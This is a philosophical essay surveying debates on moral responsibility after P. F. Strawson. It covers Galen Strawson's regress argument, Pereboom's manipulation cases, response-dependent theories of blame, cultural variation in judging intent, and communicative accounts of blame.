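Strawson also held that people are too deeply committed to the reactive attitudes to give them up because of a theory. Dana Nelkin, Gary Watson and Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, have all questioned this. Some people seem able to become less attached to these attitudes, and Russell's distinction between being prone to an emotion and having it on a particular occasion helps to explain how. People may be unable to stop being prone to resentment, just as they can't stop being prone to fear. But Ruth can stop resenting Daniel if she learns that an anaesthetic made him talk. If she came to believe that nobody ever deserves resentment, she might give it up in the same way, case by case and with some relapses. Giving up resentment would not necessarily make her cold. Russell reports that several critics regard love and friendship as distinct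 from the reactive attitudes.

Even if nobody could loosen these attitudes at all, this would not show that they are justified. Watson, whom Heyndels quotes, asks, "So what if it's true?" A pessimist who fears that there is good reason to abandon blame would not be reassured to hear that people could not act on that reason. Russell thinks this inability would be more disturbing than scepticism, because people would be stuck with attitudes they recognised as unjust.

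In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) argues that our belief in ultimate responsibility is false, but that we can't give it up because of how we experience choice. In his example, you are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. What you do next seems completely up to you, and it will still seem so if you accept an argument that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

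Hill (2024), in *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, combines much of P. F. Strawson's view with the conclusion that nobody is responsible. He agrees that we cannot give up the reactive attitudes, that losing them would be terrible, and that being responsible consists in being an appropriate target of them. But perhaps nobody is ever an *appropriate* target. Hill compares this with the theory that an act is wrong if and only if it violates the commands of a loving god. If the only god is evil, nothing is wrong on this theory, however many commands that god issues, because none of them comes from a loving god. Hill therefore accepts the explanatory claim but denies that responsibility is immune to determinism.

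Strawson answered such critics that the framework of reactive attitudes neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. Heyndels thinks Hieronymi interprets this correctly, but that she would need many more examples of meaningless demands for justification to persuade an incompatibilist. In any case, Russell's objection doesn't require an outside standpoint. The practice already requires people to withhold resentment when there is a valid plea, and Russell asks whether determinism might provide one in every case.

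For the same reason, appealing to what human life would gain or lose doesn't help Strawson. Suppose people could choose whether to remain prone to resentment, and chose to because life would be poorer without it. They would still have to withhold resentment from anyone with a valid plea, even if everyone had one.

### Galen Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson's argument against responsibility does not depend on determinism. In outline:

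1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how they are, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
4. They could make such a choice only if they already had some principles of choice, such as values and preferences.
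5. To be truly responsible for the choice, they must also have chosen those principles, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.
7. So nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

He allows that people can change. Daniel could train himself to be more discreet, but whether he tried, and how far he succeeded, would depend on what he was already like. If a random event in Daniel's brain made him more considerate, he would not be responsible for that event either.

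Galen Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible to suppose that some people justly suffer eternal torment in hell. Ruth's resentment hardly seems to presuppose anything so extreme, so we may doubt the step from the first premise to the second. P. F. Strawson rejected the demand for ultimate responsibility in a late reply to Simon Blackburn. He said that justice requires free action but not a condition that no one can coherently state.

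Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the requirement that people must create themselves to be morally responsible. Galen Strawson similarly concedes that people strongly tend to think they can be truly responsible simply because they are fully aware of themselves as facing a choice. His argument makes a strong case that nobody is the ultimate author of their own character, but a much weaker case that ordinary blame requires anyone to be.

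### The four cases of Plum

Derk Pereboom's argument concerns desert, which he calls "basic" because it depends only on what a person did and on their understanding of its moral status, according to the review of *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The argument does not depend on the idea of hell, or even on the idea that people create themselves.

Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, quote them in full. In each case, Plum's desire to kill is one that he endorses and could in principle resist. He is often selfish but sometimes acts on moral reasons, and his way of reasoning would have led him to refrain in some situations where his reasons were different. He therefore meets the conditions that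 leading compatibilists regard as sufficient for responsibility. Only the source of his selfish reasoning varies:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to reason, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will result in his decision to kill. He would not have killed White without their intervention.
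2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason in a way that is often selfish, intending that in his present circumstances it would lead him to kill.
3. The training practices of Plum's community gave him the same way of reasoning before he was able to prevent or alter them.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a universe where determinism is true, and his reasoning has the same character.

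Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He finds no morally relevant difference between one case and the next in the series of four. He thinks the best explanation of the first judgment is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision, and this is equally true in the fourth case.

Pereboom argues that our practice of holding people responsible already exempts those whom others have manipulated, and that it requires us to treat like cases alike. If he is right, the practice's own standards would exempt everyone in a deterministic world. The exemption for manipulation partly fits Strawson's view, since he listed acting on a hypnotist's suggestion among the pleas that suspend resentment.

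Compatibilists have replied in two main ways, which Michael McKenna calls the soft line and the hard line. A soft-line reply accepts that Plum is not responsible in at least one of the manipulation cases, but finds a relevant difference between that case and ordinary determinism. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) takes this line against the first case, on the grounds that direct manipulation undermines Plum's intentional agency as well as his freedom. This reply would not cover the second case, in which the neuroscientists do nothing after programming him. Fischer suggests instead that the mechanism behind a manipulated decision may not be the person's own. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, answers that Plum seems to own his mechanism as much in the first case as in the second.

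McKenna thinks that soft-line replies will eventually fail. As Levy explains in *Socializing Responsibility*, whatever condition a compatibilist says Plum fails to meet, Pereboom can rewrite the story so that Plum meets it. The exception is the condition that nobody manipulated Plum, but a compatibilist who relies on that condition must explain why manipulation matters if determinism doesn't.

Levy suggests asking whether Plum and the neuroscientists together make up an agent that responds to reasons. If they do, there may be an agent to blame even where Plum alone lacks the necessary control. This applies the capacity claim, but it doesn't help with the fourth case, which has no manipulators.

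Latham and Tierney offer a soft-line reply designed for followers of Strawson. In Pereboom's manipulation cases only Plum is manipulated, whereas determinism applies to everyone. We could exempt Plum and carry on blaming and thanking each other, but exempting everyone would destroy the practice. If Pereboom changes the story so that everyone is manipulated, they argue, it is no longer clear that Plum is not responsible. If he changes it so that only Plum is determined, his conclusion no longer applies to a world where everyone is determined.

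Hill accepts this as an objection to Pereboom's position, but argues that his own version of the view that nobody is responsible escapes it. Believing that nobody is responsible would destroy the practice, but Hill thinks people can't believe this, so the practice would survive even if it were true. If he is right, the loss of the practice no longer distinguishes exempting everyone from exempting one person. But Latham and Tierney could strengthen their distinction by adding Hieronymi's claim that demands adjust to what people are generally like. Then a condition might exempt one person but not a population that all shared it, whatever the consequences of believing otherwise. They would still have to explain why being determined is that sort of condition.

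McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, takes the hard line and resists, even in the first case, the judgment that Plum is not responsible. If Plum meets every condition for responsibility, it should not matter how he came to meet them. The neuroscientists may be responsible too, but this need not make Plum less responsible. Someone who gives weight to quality of will has a further reason to consider Plum responsible, because he shows a murderous disregard for White, acting on a desire he endorses.

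Many people will find this hard to accept, but if there is no relevant difference between the cases, the reasoning can run in either direction. Someone who is sure that a manipulated man cannot be responsible will conclude that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world, while someone who is surer that ordinary selfish murderers are responsible will conclude that Plum is responsible in all four cases. We cannot decide from the cases alone which judgment to give up.

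### Wallace on what the pleas have in common

R. Jay Wallace looks for a reason to prefer one of these judgments in the pleas that people already accept. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) he asks when it is fair to hold someone to moral demands. Excuses, he argues, show that a person did not really choose to violate one. Exemptions show that the person lacks what he calls reflective self-control. As Russell explains, this consists of the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in the light of them. Wallace's argument then goes roughly like this:

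1. Accepted excuses apply to people who did not choose to violate a moral demand.
2. Accepted exemptions apply to people who lack the powers of reflective self-control.
3. Determinism does not imply that nobody chooses to violate moral demands, or that everybody lacks these powers.
4. So no accepted excuse or exemption becomes universal if determinism is true.

Someone who knows French keeps the ability to speak it when she is silent, even if something determined her to be silent. Wallace thinks that people can likewise have the powers of reflective self-control without exercising them. If he is right, Daniel could still have had these powers when he betrayed Ruth, even if determinism left him no genuine alternative. This supplies the account of capacity that Russell found missing in Strawson. On this account, everyone could lack these powers, as they would after the virus, but determinism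 would not make this so.

Prasad's objection applies here too, since determinism might make blame unfair in a way the accepted pleas do not cover. But Wallace is better placed to answer it than Strawson was in 1962, because Wallace explains why the accepted pleas make blame unfair. An incompatibilist then has to offer a better explanation. Pereboom's is that people do not deserve blame for actions determined by factors beyond their control.

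Wallace and Pereboom disagree about when hypnosis exempts a person from responsibility. Wallace's account implies that it should do so only if it takes away the person's power to grasp moral reasons or to act on them, while on Pereboom's it is enough that the hypnotist's suggestion determined the act. Both accounts can explain why we do not blame someone in a trance. But Pereboom designed the first Plum case so that Plum keeps these powers while an outside cause determines what he does. Wallace must therefore either find some other power that Plum lacks or accept that Plum is responsible.

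Russell also objects that Wallace's account ties responsibility closely to moral obligation as modern Western culture understands it. He doubts that all human societies have shared that understanding. If they haven't, human nature does not commit people to this framework, and they can reasonably ask for a justification of it after all.

### What remains of the 1962 arguments

Strawson's argument about excuses works, provided that "He had no alternative" refers to particular obstacles and not to determinism, since determinism does not turn malice into an accident. His argument about exemptions fails if it rests only on the meaning of "abnormal". To work, it needs either Hieronymi's account of how demands adjust or Wallace's account of the powers that responsibility requires. Strawson himself stopped arguing that, because determinism implies none of the familiar pleas, it must be irrelevant.

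Strawson may be right that most people cannot give up the reactive attitudes, but that does not justify those attitudes. His rejection of external justification is still a good reply to someone who asks what entitles people to be prone to resentment at all, but it doesn't answer Pereboom, who relies on judgments made within the practice. Whether blame is immune to determinism therefore depends on why those judgments excuse the people they do. If Wallace is right about why, Ruth can blame Daniel even if determinism is true, but if Pereboom is right, she would be breaking a rule she already follows when she excuses someone who acted under hypnosis.

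## Are people responsible because we hold them responsible?

Wallace and Pereboom disagree about why hypnosis excuses people, but both look for the answer in how people already blame and excuse each other. According to the explanatory claim, the answer can only be found there, because the practice of holding people responsible explains what it is to be responsible.

Gary Watson found this claim in Strawson's lecture and gave it its best-known formulation in 1987. "It is not that we hold people responsible because they are responsible," he wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. On his reading, the practice is a way of expressing concerns and demands about how we treat each other, not a set of beliefs. So Ruth resents Daniel because she sees that he betrayed a confidence and did not much care, not because she first detects that he is responsible. These facts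 make him responsible because they are the sort of thing people resent.

In 1980, Bennett had proposed a related reading, which the encyclopedia calls non-cognitivist. On this reading, someone who says that Daniel is to blame expresses an attitude towards him rather than reporting a fact, much like someone who says "Shame on you!" That would explain why blaming someone seems to take more than believing something about them. But people also say things like "If Daniel is to blame, he owes Ruth an apology" when they have no idea who leaked the secret, and then they aren't expressing resentment of anyone. Non-cognitivism about morality in general faces the same difficulty. The main later versions of the explanatory claim avoid it by accepting that there are facts about who is responsible and trying to show how those facts depend on the practice.

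### Todd's dilemma

Patrick Todd doubts that this can work. His argument, in *Strawson, moral responsibility, and the "Order of Explanation"* (2016), is that followers of Strawson waver between two readings of the claim. Beglin, in *Responsibility, Libertarians, and the "Facts as We Know Them"*, states them roughly as follows:

- Whether someone is responsible depends on whether it is *appropriate* to hold them responsible.
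- Whether someone is responsible depends on whether the community *does* hold them responsible, or is disposed to.

If responsibility depends on what the community does, then a community that blamed toddlers would make them responsible, which is absurd. If it depends on whether holding someone responsible is appropriate, the claim is plausible, but it no longer counts against libertarians. Strawson's followers meant it to count against them. Libertarians are incompatibilists who think that people do have the freedom determinism would rule out. They can agree that people are responsible when it is appropriate to hold them responsible, and add that this is appropriate only if people have that freedom.

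Heyndels and De Mesel point out in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility* that Todd also asks what makes a response appropriate. In Ruth's case, the obvious answer is that Daniel is to blame, but anyone who gives that answer is again putting the fact that he is responsible before the practice of holding him responsible.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had already raised this objection in 1993, with other examples. They imagined a society that never held women or minorities responsible, and another that held people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. Both societies would be making a mistake. Never resenting women, whatever they did, would mean treating them all as children. But if being responsible is just being held responsible, neither society is mistaken, and each society's practice is beyond criticism simply because it is that society's practice.

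De Mesel and Heyndels accept that our practice of holding people responsible fixes the criteria for being responsible, such as having certain mental capacities, but not that it fixes who meets them. If everyone began calling chairs "tables", no chair would become a table, but the word would come to mean something else, which they write as "table\*". Likewise, if we systematically blamed people we knew to be severely mentally ill, those people would not become responsible. The word "responsible" would change its meaning, and they would be responsible\* in the new sense.

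This removes the absurdity, but it makes the explanatory claim look rather thin. Usage also fixes what counts as a planet, and nobody concludes that Mars is a planet because of anything astronomers do. A believer in the ledger can say the same about responsibility: people decide what the word means, but whether Daniel fits that meaning doesn't depend on what anybody feels. De Mesel and Heyndels also agree with Todd that their version does not rule out incompatibilism. To reach compatibilism, they need the further premise that determinism isn't among the things that count against responsibility in our practice, and Wallace and Pereboom disagree about that premise. If the explanatory claim is to be special to responsibility, it needs an account of what in the practice explains why people are responsible.

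### Fairness, anger and concern

Wallace finds it hard to make sense of the idea that facts about responsibility are wholly prior to our practices, which must somehow match them. He concludes that there are facts about responsibility, but that they are "somehow dependent on our practices of holding people responsible". On his account, a person is responsible when it would be fair to hold them to moral demands and blame them for violations. Whether this is fair depends on what the practice involves. Blame is unpleasant to receive and implies that the person should have done better, so it would be unfair to blame someone who could not grasp the demand. If holding people responsible were more like giving marks for a performance, it might be fair to hold many more people responsible.

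It is less clear where the fairness comes from. Wallace thinks our practices are organised around a commitment to fairness. If that is only a fact about our practices, he cannot criticise a society that lacks this commitment. If fairness binds people whether or not they recognise it, he can criticise such a society, but then part of what makes people responsible lies outside the practice.

David Shoemaker's version begins with jokes. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, lists things people find funny, including a good impression of Christopher Walken, Laurel and Hardy failing to get a piano upstairs, and Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. He doubts that they share any property that we could describe without mentioning amusement. Some theorists suggest incongruity, but a Dalí painting is incongruous and mostly just baffling. Nor is the funny simply whatever makes people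 laugh, since we can sensibly insist that a popular comedian is not funny. Shoemaker concludes that to be funny is to *merit* amusement, and he thinks blame works in the same way:

Someone is blameworthy for something if and only if, and because, they merit anger for it.

He speaks of anger rather than resentment because many philosophers now treat resentment as including a judgment that the other person did wrong, which would settle in advance whether being responsible or being held responsible comes first. He means feeling anger, not showing it, so whether Ruth should shout at Daniel is a separate ethical question.

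Shoemaker looks for exceptions to a rival view, which says that people are blameworthy when they do something bad knowingly, voluntarily and under their own control, and that this is what makes anger appropriate. A roofer tosses heavy slates to the ground without checking whether anyone is below, and just misses you. He seems blameworthy, though it never crossed his mind that he was doing anything wrong. A man in a cinema laughs every time someone beats a woman in the film. He didn't choose to find it funny, and probably couldn't choose not to.

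Shoemaker also cites experiments he ran with David Faraci. One used Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, the son of a cruel dictator, who grows up sharing his father's values and has peasants beaten on a whim. Participants rated JoJo's blameworthiness at about 5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated a comparable man without such an upbringing at about 6. So they thought that growing up in moral ignorance excused JoJo a little, but not much. Shoemaker admits that the participants may not have been thinking of the kind of blame that involves anger.

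There are exceptions in the other direction too. In *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her children will die. Michael McKenna uses her case to argue that someone can do wrong knowingly and freely without being blameworthy, because she bears her children no ill will. Or suppose two drivers are texting, equally recklessly, and a dog runs out in front of one of them. Many people would think this driver merits more anger than the other. A theorist can keep adding conditions to deal with such cases, but Shoemaker thinks the only thing the items on the resulting list have in common is that they "tend to strike us in the angry way".

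A believer in the ledger could reply that blameworthiness is complicated, or that we are wrong to be angrier with the unlucky driver. Shoemaker answers the second reply by pointing out that philosophers who want us to correct some of our reactions rely on others as evidence, such as our reluctance to blame someone who unknowingly serves poisoned sugar. He sees no principled way to favour one set over the other. He isn't troubled if the reactions are inconsistent. We find some odd walks funny and others not, and there may be no reason except that we are like that. This would give him a quick reply to Pereboom, since our anger might lapse when we hear about hypnosis and not when we hear about determinism, and there would be nothing more to explain. But nobody is harmed when we don't find a walk funny. A person who is blamed when someone relevantly similar is excused has a complaint, and "we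 are like that" does not seem to answer it.

Heyndels and De Mesel raise a more basic problem, which is that Shoemaker is unclear about what it takes to merit anger. He sometimes writes as if whatever triggers our anger merits it, but that leads back to a view he rejects, that the blameworthy is whatever typically makes people angry. At other times he refers to a properly working sense of anger. But if the standard for working properly would stay the same however our reactions changed, it is hard to see how blameworthiness depends on our reactions. They also think he dismisses knowledge and control too quickly. Someone who groans and clutches a leg is normally in pain, although people can fake it. Similarly, doing something bad knowingly and under control may normally make a person blameworthy, even if there are exceptions like Sophie.

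Beglin seeks a middle position between basing responsibility on what people happen to do and basing it on standards "written, as it were, in Plato's heaven", in Todd's phrase. He suggests looking at why people hold each other responsible. A restaurant kitchen's routines, for example, express a concern with getting food out efficiently, and they are bad if they serve that concern poorly. Our responsibility practices likewise express concerns, above all with the quality of other people's wills, and we can criticise the practices in terms of those concerns. A whole society could go wrong in this way, for example by failing to notice that small children don't understand the consequences of what they do, and so can't show the kind of disregard that people mind.

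Beglin thinks that our concern with one another's wills serves no further purpose, unlike a restaurant owner's concern with efficiency, which serves to make money. According to Beglin (2018), in *Taking Each Other Seriously*, when we have this concern about someone, we treat that person's view of what matters as having a certain authority, so that it can challenge or support our own. If Daniel treats Ruth's illness as an amusing bit of news, this bears on how seriously others should take it, and she minds. She would not mind in the same way if a four-year-old treated it like that.

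Beglin accepts that a libertarian could adopt all of this. He argues only that the burden is then on the libertarian to find some basic human concern that makes determinism relevant. The concerns that come to mind are about social and psychological facts, such as whether Daniel meant it. That seems right about resentment, though Pereboom would say that people also care about desert, and that the case of Plum shows this.

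### What can anyone say to the village?

Suppose a child in a village falls ill, and the neighbours blame Agnes, an elderly widow, for bewitching him out of spite. They all agree, and have always dealt with illness this way.

Only someone who thinks that being responsible is simply being held responsible has to say that the neighbours are right about Agnes. De Mesel and Heyndels use witches to make the general point that our practices settle what it would take for someone to be a witch, but not whether there are any. For Wallace, blaming Agnes is unfair because she did not choose to break any demand. Shoemaker can say that she doesn't merit the neighbours' anger, since she showed the boy no ill will. Beglin can say that the neighbours care whether people wish each other harm, and are mistaken about whether Agnes did. Even Bennett, who can't call the accusation a false report, can say that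 it expresses an attitude based on a false belief. If a doctor showed the neighbours that the well was contaminated, they would have reason, by their own standards, to apologise to Agnes.

The case is harder if the villagers are right about the facts. Suppose Agnes did make the boy ill, by passing on a fever she didn't know she had. The villagers call this witchcraft. They agree that she is fond of him and could not have known about the fever, but they blame her anyway.

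Wallace will still say that this is unfair. If the villagers care about fairness in other matters, he can accuse them of inconsistency. If they don't, he must appeal to a standard outside their practice. Shoemaker can say that their sense of anger is defective, as it might be after a brutal upbringing. But he allows that people with equally refined sensibilities may disagree in the end, with nothing to show that either side is wrong. That is easy to accept about whether to be angry with a partner who fails to notice a haircut, but harder when the villagers are about to drive Agnes from her home.

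Beglin would doubt that the villagers are entirely like this. They presumably distinguish a shove from a stumble when they deal with each other, and if so, they have the concern that they ignore in treating Agnes as they do. He denies that beings who lacked this concern altogether would, or should, share our concepts. De Mesel and Heyndels would say that such beings hold Agnes responsible\*, which differs from holding her responsible and which they think would involve sadness or disappointment rather than resentment. But villagers who hate Agnes and want her gone seem to be doing something all too familiar. De Mesel and Heyndels also follow Strawson in refusing to justify our criteria as a whole, and they compare asking for such a justification to asking whether the grammar of a language is correct. But people do no harm by speaking a language with a different grammar, so we have less reason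 to ask who is right about grammar.

Anyone can still tell the villagers that they are being cruel and that Agnes will die if they drive her out in winter. Those are good reasons to stop, and they don't depend on any theory of responsibility.

### How much do intentions matter elsewhere?

Beglin's reply depends on the claim that every human community cares about the difference between deliberate and accidental harm. He calls this an empirical matter but offers no data. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues collected relevant data for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). They presented short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and the other two were in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. In the stories, someone took another person's property, struck someone,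 poisoned a water supply or ate a forbidden food. The researchers varied whether the person did so on purpose, and also tested the effect of mitigating circumstances.

People in every society gave such factors some weight, but how much varied greatly, and so did the kinds of wrongdoing for which they mattered. Intentions made the most difference in Los Angeles and very little on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The researchers suggest that the great weight people in industrial societies give to intentions may be a fairly recent product of their culture.

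Rita McNamara and colleagues followed this up in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019). Yasawans think it improper to speculate about what is in other people's minds. In the first of two studies, they judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, unlike the North Americans and Indo-Fijians in the sample. In the second, the researchers had participants think about thoughts before judging, and the Yasawans then judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents.

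This gives Beglin's view some support. The Yasawans could evidently tell an accident from an attempt, and the second study suggests that they cared about the difference once they attended to it. But their practice also includes how they ordinarily judge and their norm against guessing at other people's thoughts. One could equally say that the researchers briefly led them to judge like North Americans. Judging a character in a story is also quite different from resenting a neighbour.

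Tamler Sommers draws a relativist conclusion from this kind of variation. Shoemaker reports that Sommers points to the ancient Greeks, who treated Oedipus as blameworthy although he was not at fault, and to some honour cultures, where people take revenge on an offender's brother or fellow tribesman. Sommers argues that theories of responsibility rest in the end on considered intuitions, and that because these differ from culture to culture, no conditions of responsibility hold for everyone.

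Shoemaker replies that people everywhere may share an emotion even if different things set it off. The Greeks paid more attention than we do to character, and so to shame and disdain, but Aristotle's description of anger as a response to a slight is easy to recognise. Shoemaker adds that cultures often differ in how people express anger, which is a matter of ethics. So a man who kills his enemy's brother need not think that the brother was to blame. De Mesel and Heyndels observe that meanings can overlap, and that a society with somewhat different criteria may have a concept of responsibility much like ours. Emilsson (2024), in *Minimal Optimism*, argues that people are inescapably committed to the concept of responsibility but not to any particular conception of it.

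These replies make it plausible that all societies have something we can recognise as blame, but only by defining blame very broadly. If what societies share is a tendency to get angry at ill will and some allowance for accidents, that does not settle whether the village may blame Agnes for a fever she didn't know about. Sommers could accept that societies share this much and keep most of his conclusion.

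### Blame and power

Suppose nearly all the women the villagers accuse are poor widows, and nobody ever accuses a landowner's wife. Then the villagers' shared belief in witchcraft only partly explains their accusations, which also depend on who can retaliate.

Kate Manne thinks something similar is true of ordinary blame. According to Stedtler and Leventi's *Who is responsible?* (2025), she argues that reactive attitudes often track differences in power and serve to keep vulnerable groups behaving as others expect. A woman who declines to smooth over a colleague's rudeness may be resented, as though she had withheld something she owed him. This is awkward for anyone who wants to learn about responsibility from what people resent, because the resentment is sincere. Stedtler and Leventi add that people need a certain standing to have their resentment heard. If someone treads on your foot and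 feels no need to apologise, you learn that you are someone others can disrespect.

Hutchison and colleagues complain that even recent social theories of responsibility describe our practices as "reciprocal exchanges between equally empowered and situated agents". Ruth and Daniel are friends, so she can tell him what she thinks of him. If he were her manager, she might have to hide her resentment, while his annoyance with her could keep her from being promoted.

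Others object that the practice leaves people out. In his lecture, Strawson exempted people he described as schizophrenic. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) reports Jules Holroyd's argument that making responsibility depend on existing practice serves such people badly. If the practice defines who counts as responsible, and people with certain diagnoses have had little say in it, they will find it hard to argue from within it that they should count.

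Strawson's followers can accept much of this, because much of the criticism people need is of the kind he allowed inside the practice. If magistrates believe a rich man's son when he says he didn't mean it, but never believe a poor man's son, they are applying an accepted excuse unequally. If a psychiatrist exempts a patient from responsibility by assuming she cannot understand a promise, when she plainly can, the psychiatrist is misapplying the exemption.

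People can also ask how a practice came about. Russell (2024), in *Responsibility After 'Morality'*, compares Strawson with Bernard Williams, who thought that telling the history of a value could strengthen or weaken our confidence in it. Williams used such a history against a conception of blame that requires the wrongdoer to have had a kind of total control, and he traced this conception largely to Christianity. Even if people cannot give up the reactive attitudes, they could still lose confidence in some conceptions of blame that have grown up around those attitudes. A villager who learned that accusations of witchcraft had usually served to get widows off their land could lose confidence in the accusations and still resent a neighbour who cheated him.

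But blame can be unjust even when it follows the rules of the practice in which it occurs. Stedtler and Leventi mention Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim to escape from slavery although he has always been taught that he ought to send Jim back. His neighbours would be indignant even if they understood his intentions, because by their norms he had shown disregard for Jim's owner. Beglin allows that what counts as ill will can vary with a community's norms, so we cannot show that these neighbours are wrong by appealing only to a concern with ill will.

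A follower of Strawson can reply that the explanatory claim is about what makes people responsible, and need not also determine which demands they may make on each other.

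## What does blame say to a person, and who can be addressed by it?

Suppose Ruth says to Daniel, "I told you that in confidence. How could you?" She wants a response from him, such as an apology or at least an explanation. She isn't informing him that he did wrong, which he probably knows. Several philosophers model blame in general on exchanges like this. If they are right, then to know who can be responsible we have to ask who can take part in such an exchange. The answer might also account for why people exempt small children and the severely deluded, which Strawson never properly explained.

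### Five accounts of what Ruth is doing

Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of his 1987 essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil", starts from a gap in Strawson's account, which leaves unclear why we exempt a spiteful child or a hostile psychotic person if resentment responds to ill will. An incompatibilist will say we exempt them because something determined their behaviour, and Strawson's optimist will say that blaming them would have no effect. Watson suggests instead that it makes no sense to address a moral demand to someone who can't understand it. He thinks resentment is already the beginning of a complaint and a demand, even when people keep it to themselves. If Daniel could not understand what he owed Ruth, she might still frighten him into keeping quiet next time, but her complaint would have failed as a moral demand.

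Watson extends this to the plea "He wasn't himself". Suppose Daniel had just lost his job and was under terrible strain. He understands Ruth's complaint, but he rejects what he did as firmly as she does, so there seems little point in her pressing it. Watson admits this needs more work. People often say that drink reveals someone's true self, though he has never heard anyone say the same of stress. It is also not obvious why conduct under stress doesn't show what a person is like under stress.

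Strawson also thought that blaming someone involves some readiness to see them suffer. Watson disagrees, in a passage that Smith quotes at length in *Gary Watson*. Watson's examples are Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors and demanded consideration from them, largely without malice. He thinks that blame without vindictiveness is an appeal to another person as a moral agent, and that the limits of responsibility are "the boundaries of intelligible moral address".

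Stephen Darwall focuses more on the authority behind the demand. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) he imagines someone standing on your foot. You could tell that person you are in pain, which gives them a reason to move that anyone able to relieve the pain would share. Or you could demand that they get off, which gives them a reason that depends on your authority to demand it. Similarly, Ruth could tell Daniel that gossip hurts people, but when she blames him, she claims the authority to hold him to his duty of silence. She also assumes that he can recognise this authority and hold himself to the same demand. If he keeps quiet in future only because he fears her temper, he hasn't accepted the demand.

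Michael McKenna treats Ruth's blame as a reply in a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the stages he describes in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012). Daniel's indiscretion is a "moral contribution", Ruth's rebuke is "moral address", and his apology or excuse is his "moral account" of himself. Ruth may then forgive him, or tell him that having had a few drinks is no excuse. On this view, Daniel's indiscretion is rather like a remark. Ruth takes it to mean that her privacy matters less to him than a good story, but she may have misunderstood him.

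On T. M. Scanlon's account, Ruth can blame Daniel without saying anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) explains, he thinks that to blame Daniel, she must judge that Daniel has impaired their relationship and revise her attitudes and intentions towards him accordingly. She might stop confiding in him or looking forward to his visits. R. Jay Wallace objects that this "leaves the blame out of blame", since Ruth could make these changes without any reproach. Susan Wolf describes a hot-headed but loving family whose members blame each other without thinking their relationships impaired. George Sher points out that most victims of car theft don't know the thief. Scanlon replies that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another, but it is doubtful whether such a thin relationship explains why the victim is blaming anyone.

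Like Scanlon, Angela Smith thinks blame involves a change of attitude towards someone, but she counts the change as blame only if it is a form of protest. Ruth might stop telling Daniel things only because he can't keep a secret, just as she would stop carrying papers in a torn bag. Or she might stop because she refuses to let him treat her illness as gossip. According to Smith, she is blaming him only in the second case. Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Talbert also treat resentment as protest. In a 2001 paper on forgiveness, Hieronymi argued that there is still something to protest after a wrong is over because, if nobody repudiates it, it stands as a claim that the victim may be treated in that way.

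One question in the encyclopedia is whether we can explain what protest is without already mentioning blame. We can to some extent, since people may protest a council's closure of a library while accepting that the council has run out of money and nobody is at fault. But this example shows that blame is only one kind of protest, so anyone who explains blame as protest still has to specify which kind.

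Michael Smith doubts that holding people responsible requires an urge to address them. If a competitor opens a coffee shop next to yours, runs out of pastries, is gruff with his customers and eventually goes bankrupt, you can hold him responsible for the failure even though you hoped for it all along and never felt inclined to urge him to do better. Michael Smith proposes that holding someone responsible means noting that they did harm without justification or excuse, so that you can trust them less if a pattern emerges.

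But the competitor has mainly harmed himself. You may hold him responsible in the way you hold a chess player responsible for losing her queen, but it doesn't follow that you could hold Daniel responsible for wronging Ruth in the same detached way. Smith's proposal is also open to Wallace's complaint about Scanlon, because Ruth could keep such a record on Daniel without reproaching him for anything.

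### Private blame and the dead

Ruth may never tell Daniel what she thinks. Brink and Nelkin object that accounts based on communication cannot easily explain blame that nobody expresses. Accounts of blame as protest seem to have the same problem, since workers who privately think their conditions unfair are not yet protesting. The problem is most obvious for McKenna. *A dialectical model of moral address* (Botting, 2016) explains that McKenna uses "holding responsible" to mean overt and directed acts of praise or blame. He therefore has to explain silent blame by its relation to spoken blame.

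In later work Watson replied that resentment is "meant to be expressed", though only in "some elusive sense". Suppose Ruth writes Daniel a furious letter and burns it. She has communicated nothing, but she wrote it to him, and it would have been absurd to write it to a baby. Silent resentment could likewise be a complaint in a form that would make sense to send. This is weaker than saying that blame *is* communication, but it is enough for Watson's explanation of exemptions, which depends on whether the other person could understand the complaint, not on whether they receive it.

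It is harder to see how anyone could address the dead. Philosophers who identify blame with an emotion can say that we only judge Nero blameworthy for the burning of Rome, and don't really blame him. Watson says that thinking badly of people affects how we treat them, and that these effects are hypothetical if the people are dead. On Scanlon's account, Ruth could still revise her attitude to a dead friend, perhaps by no longer mourning him as someone she could trust, but most of us have little relationship with Nero to revise.

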